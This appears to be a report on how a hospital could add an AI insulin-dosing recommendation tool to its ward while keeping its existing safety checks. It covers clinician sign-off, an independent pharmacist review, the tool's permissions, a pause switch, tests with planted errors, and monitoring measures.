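*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For half of the patients, software used finger-prick glucose results to propose insulin doses for the next 24 hours, which doctors reviewed on their morning round. For the others, specialists with more than ten years' experience set the doses. Over five days, glucose stayed in the target range 76% of the time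 with the tool and 74% without it, so the tool did about as well as the specialists. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar.

The trial is good evidence for letting a tool recommend doses to doctors on a diabetes ward. It is weaker evidence for this patient, because it excluded people with severe infections and did not cover those on steroids. It was also too small to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes.

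### The checks that have to survive

The hospital should start by listing what each existing check catches and what the tool might do to it. Each check then gets a condition that the design must meet:

| Existing check | Error it stops | Condition for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | A dose that does not suit the patient | The doctor looks at the readings as well as the proposed number |
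| Pharmacist's review | A dose too high for her kidneys, the wrong product, a duplicate order | The pharmacist judges the dose before seeing the AI proposal |
| Nurse's questions at 10 pm | A dose that has become unsafe since the doctor signed | The nurse can still hold the dose and phone |
| Second nurse's check | A pen set to the wrong number | The second nurse works from the signed order |
| Barcode scan | The wrong patient or product | An unsigned proposal never counts as an active order |
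| Overnight glucose test | Harm from an error that got past everyone | Staff keep testing at the same times |

Relias Media's *IV insulin* describes an older case that shows why each person should check the original order. A nurse phoned the pharmacy and mistakenly asked for insulin at double the concentration. The pharmacist prepared it without seeing the order and did not notice that the patient had no diagnosis of diabetes. A second nurse did not independently verify the drug or the rate, and the patient suffered permanent nervous system damage. The process included several checks, but each person relied on the one before. An AI proposal at the start of the chain could mislead everyone after it in the same way.

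### How much the tool may do

An AI tool can inform, draft, recommend or act. The more it does, the stronger the approval it needs:

| Level | Insulin example | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Charts the glucose readings | The hospital approves the display, and nobody signs each chart |
| Drafts | Writes out an order for the 24 units that the doctor has chosen | The doctor reads the order and signs it |
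| Recommends | Proposes 24 units before anyone has chosen a dose | The doctor decides on the dose and signs, and a pharmacist reviews it |
| Acts | Changes the dose itself | The hospital approves the criteria and stop rules in advance, and the law must allow it |

The insulin tool should only recommend doses. The Shanghai trial supports only this use, because doctors reviewed every dose the tool proposed. In England, a prescriber would have to authorise the dose anyway.

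If software chooses the number on an order form, the hospital should treat the form as a recommendation, because the doctor has to decide whether the number is right as well as proofread the text. This applies even though the supplier may call the product a drafting tool because it fills in the form for the doctor to sign. The four levels are a way of reasoning about risk, and a hospital could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

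The tool also needs its own login. This should let it read the glucose results, kidney tests and drug chart, and write a proposal, but not sign, change or cancel an order.

The tool should not be able to do anything that the person using it may not do. A nurse who cannot prescribe could ask the tool for a proposal and pass it to the doctor, but could not use the tool to turn it into an order. Before launch, a tester should log in as each type of user and try to place an insulin order. This test is worth an afternoon's work because permissions are easy to get wrong, as the Kenyan trial found. The case for the separate login comes from reasoning about how audit logs work, not from a trial.

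### Labelling the proposal

Until the doctor signs, the record should mark the proposal "AI proposal, not verified" and show the time, the software version and the readings it used. The proposal should sit outside the drug chart, so nobody can give insulin from it and no other system can copy it as fact. It should expire before the next injection is due, or sooner if the patient has a low reading.

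After the doctor signs, the label on the software's proposal should change instead of disappearing. If the supplier later reports a fault, an investigator can use entries such as "proposed by software, dose decided by Dr Shah, 9.40 am" to find every affected patient. The night nurse can also see from the entry that a person has considered the dose.

Reasoning from past failures, including the false diabetes diagnosis in London, supports these labels. But staff stop noticing a warning that appears on everything, so the hospital should keep the "not verified" label for outputs that could affect treatment and leave it off a glucose chart.

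### What the doctor has to confirm

A button marked "reviewed" shows only that somebody clicked it. The ordering screen should instead ask the doctor for the few facts that would change the dose. For this patient, the doctor would enter:

- whether she received her insulin on each of the last three nights
- whether she is eating normally
- the date and result of her latest kidney test
- whether she has started steroids or another drug that raises glucose.

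If a patient missed Tuesday's injection, a high reading on Wednesday is not a reason to raise the dose. The software should leave the answers blank so that the doctor has to look them up.

ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation that gives this step some support. Second nurses using a checklist detected 15% of wrong-patient errors when it did not prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. The simulation tested identity checks, not insulin doses, so it supports specific prompts in general but not these four questions in particular. A list of 20 questions would probably do worse, because the doctor would learn to click through it.

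The doctor should also sign each insulin change separately, and the hospital should forbid bulk approval for other high-risk drugs, such as opioids and heparin. This rule is based only on reasoning.

The time of day matters too. If the tool makes its proposals for the morning round, as in Shanghai, the pharmacist has all day to review the new dose before the 10 pm injection.

### Keeping the second checker independent

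The pharmacist should first see the glucose readings, the kidney results and the current dose on screen, and enter a range of acceptable doses, such as 22 to 26 units. The software should reveal the doctor's order and the AI proposal only after the pharmacist has entered this range.

If the order is outside the range, the pharmacist and the doctor should discuss it before it goes ahead. The record should keep the pharmacist's first answer, because people can abandon a good judgement after an AI tool gives a different one, as they did in the experiment with heart sounds.

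The two nurses should also check the pen independently at the bedside. An app that reads the pen can be an extra check, but it should not replace the second nurse. ISMP Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Independent Double Checks* (2016) assumes that the second checker will understand the implications of what they are checking, and an app that reads a dial does not have that understanding.

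Expert guidance clearly supports independent checking. Examples are Shared Health's *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster from Manitoba's health authority, and Health PEI's *Performing an Independent Double Check* (2025). AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) also gives experimental support for a second checker, summarising a simulation in which two nurses identified more errors than one. But none of these sources reports a test of hiding an AI proposal from the second checker.

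Health PEI says that double checks can catch up to 95% of errors when staff do them correctly. ECRI lists one study with that result, from 2001, in which researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. It also lists a study of anaesthesia in which the figure was 58%. A hospital should not assume that its own staff will reach 95%.

Independent checks are also hard to sustain on real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites a study in which nurses independently checked dose calculations less than a third of the time. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, managers retrained the nurses and introduced a standard procedure, yet the share of calculations checked by a second nurse fell from 79% to 5%. The main reasons were that no second nurse was free and that nurses did not like to interrupt busy colleagues.

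Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) points out that a second nurse called over to help works the same shift, under the same workload, and looks at the same vial. Both nurses can make the same mistake even if they don't confer. This is a reason to have the pharmacist check the dose from somewhere else, even if a nurse is closer.

The hospital therefore has to decide where independence is worth the staff time. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, does not recommend independent double checks for every high-risk drug. Its examples of the most dangerous processes include insulin given into a vein. Some hospitals have no second check for ordinary insulin injections. Cleveland Clinic's *CNS studies insulin double checking procedure* describes five units where usual care had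 none. A hospital could hide the proposal only for patients with poor kidney function and for dose increases of 20% or more, which would include the change from 20 to 24 units.

### Switching the tool off and approving it again

The nurse in charge of the shift should be able to pause the tool on the ward at any hour without asking permission. The clinical safety officer should then decide whether it can restart. Staff need to know who holds each role, because a nurse who notices three odd proposals from the tool at 2 am has no time to look for the right committee.

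Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who oversee an AI system need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They divide oversight into three layers, which suit the insulin tool well. Doctors and nurses correct individual doses in real time, the clinical safety officer looks for patterns over weeks, and a compliance lead checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. The framework came from a seminar of specialists from several fields, so it is expert consensus and not proof that the arrangement works.

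When the tool is off, signed orders should stay valid and unsigned proposals should disappear. The ward should receive a list of patients whose proposals were waiting, so that a doctor can see those patients first. Doctors would go back to adjusting insulin from the glucose chart, which they should also do one day a month when the tool is working, to keep in practice.

Some changes should send the tool back for a new assessment before staff continue to use it:

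- The supplier changes the model or the rules it applies.
- The hospital starts to use a different insulin product or strength.
- A new group of patients becomes eligible, such as people on steroids.
- The tool gains a permission, or starts to read from a glucose sensor instead of finger-prick tests.
- The hospital weakens another check, for example by cutting the pharmacy's hours or the overnight tests.
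- A patient comes to serious harm after following a proposal.

Hospitals are most likely to forget the fifth item on this list, because the tool itself has not changed. The off switch, the downtime plan and this list are all based on reasoning.

### Testing whether sign-off works

A signature log can't show whether doctors notice wrong proposals. In Shanghai, doctors adopted 752 of the 760 proposals they received. The eight rejections could mean that the tool was wrong eight times and the doctors caught every error, or that it was wrong 16 times and they caught half. To tell which, the hospital has to know which proposals were wrong.

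It can find out safely by planting errors in a training copy of the record with invented patients, never in a live chart. One proposal might ignore a new kidney result, another might use a different patient's glucose readings, and a third might add a second order without cancelling the first. Most of the proposals should be correct, as they would be on a real ward.

Suppose ten doctors each review 40 proposals, two of them wrong, and together they correct 16 of the 20 errors, or 80%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A test this size can reveal a serious problem but cannot rank wards or doctors.

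Observers should also record how staff do the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically found or avoided six of the eight hazards despite skipping most of the double check, so a hospital that counted only hazards would not have noticed that the checks were incomplete.

Once the tool is in use on the ward, the hospital should measure how long each review takes and have two clinicians judge a sample of both accepted and rejected proposals. It needs figures from before the launch for comparison. Jared Houck, chief nursing information officer at Roper St. Francis Healthcare in South Carolina, describes a similar practice in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge*, where each AI project has defined measures before and after it starts.

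Each measure should lead to an action, or staff will collect figures that nobody uses. All the thresholds below are illustrative, and each hospital would have to set its own:

| Measure | Illustrative threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected in the test setting | Below 90% | Suspend proposals, redesign the review screen and test again |
| Wrong doses among 100 signed proposals each month | One that could have caused severe low blood sugar | Pause the tool while the clinical safety officer investigates |
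| Time from opening a proposal to signing | More than 5% under ten seconds | Look at the doctors' workload and watch some reviews |
| Overrides that were right | Three for the same reason in a month | Ask the supplier for a fix, or stop using the tool for those patients |
| Overrides that were wrong | More than one in five | Find out what misled staff, then change the display or the training |
| Near misses reported | None for two months | Ask staff whether they have stopped reporting |
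| Wait for a decision on a correct proposal | More than four hours on average | Change when the tool runs, or give doctors more time |

The measures can mislead if managers use them to judge individuals. A doctor who knows that ten seconds is the limit can leave the screen open for eleven, and a nurse whose overrides count against them will stop overriding. The hospital should act first on the tool, the screen and the workload.

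### What the nursing frameworks add

Several recent frameworks try to help nurses and managers with AI tools, but most have had little testing. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) offers seven reminders for nurses at the bedside. These include asking whether an AI output fits the nurse's own assessment and overriding it when the patient's clinical signs contradict it. A nurse who sees that a patient is sweating and confused should certainly override an output that conflicts with those signs.

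The framework draws on 14 publications, 11 of them reviews of other research. A panel of 31 nursing and healthcare professionals, at least 24 of them from Jordan, rated how relevant each reminder was. The average score was 0.78, below the 0.90 the researchers had set in advance. Human oversight scored highest, and understanding a tool's limitations and biases scored lowest. Nobody has yet tested whether nurses who use the reminders catch more errors, and Alqaisi and colleagues state that the framework is not a validated decision rule.

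Their advice to managers is more useful for this design. They want hospitals to define when an AI recommendation needs independent verification, to track overrides and near misses, and to let nurses report faults and override outputs without fear for their careers. They present this advice as their own judgement, based on the review, and say that it still needs testing.

*NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) sets out five areas of knowledge and governance for nurses, from how AI tools work to safety, ethics and disclosure. Educators could use them to plan a course. The framework is conceptual and leaves evaluation to later studies, and only one reviewer selected its sources.

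Frameworks for whole hospitals have similar gaps. The review *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* found 77 of them for acute care. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as an AI committee, and most lacked real-world applicability. *From Principles to Practice* is more practical and includes a checklist for reviewing AI tools, which its developers tried out in workshops and on example tools. These trials show that people can use the checklist, but they don't show whether using it makes patients safer. A hospital can borrow questions from any of these frameworks, but it still has to test its own arrangement.

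### What the design costs

Suppose the tool proposes six dose changes a day on one ward. If the doctor spends two minutes reviewing each change and the pharmacist spends three, the reviews take half an hour a day, or about 180 hours a year. The tests, audits and override reviews take additional time. The doctors in Shanghai rated their tool as time-saving, but they did not have all of these extra steps.

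Checks can also delay a change, and the harm from that delay depends on whether the dose is going up or down. If the pharmacist cannot review the order for 24 units by 10 pm, the woman receives 20 again and probably wakes with a glucose of about 14 mmol/L. One more night at that level is much less dangerous than too much insulin, so an increase should wait for its checks.

A proposal to reduce the dose is more urgent than one to increase it, because the higher dose stays in force until the change is approved. If the patient's glucose falls to 4.2 and the tool proposes reducing her dose to 14 units, it should alert the nurse and the doctor immediately so that the nurse can hold the injection.

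When correct proposals are delayed every day, the lost benefit adds up. Ordinary care isn't a safe baseline either. *Assessment of Insulin-related Knowledge among Healthcare Professionals in a Large Teaching Hospital* cites a 2017 national audit suggesting that almost half of UK inpatients on insulin had an insulin-related error. A good tool might help most on a general ward at a weekend, when a junior doctor sets the doses, but the Shanghai trial compared its tool only with specialists on diabetes wards.

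The hospital should therefore be willing to remove steps as well as add them. If doctors do well in repeated tests with planted errors, and a year of audits finds that the pharmacist's hidden calculation has not changed any small dose increase, the hospital could drop that calculation for small increases and keep the ordinary pharmacy review. It should keep the overnight glucose test, because no other check measures the insulin's effect.
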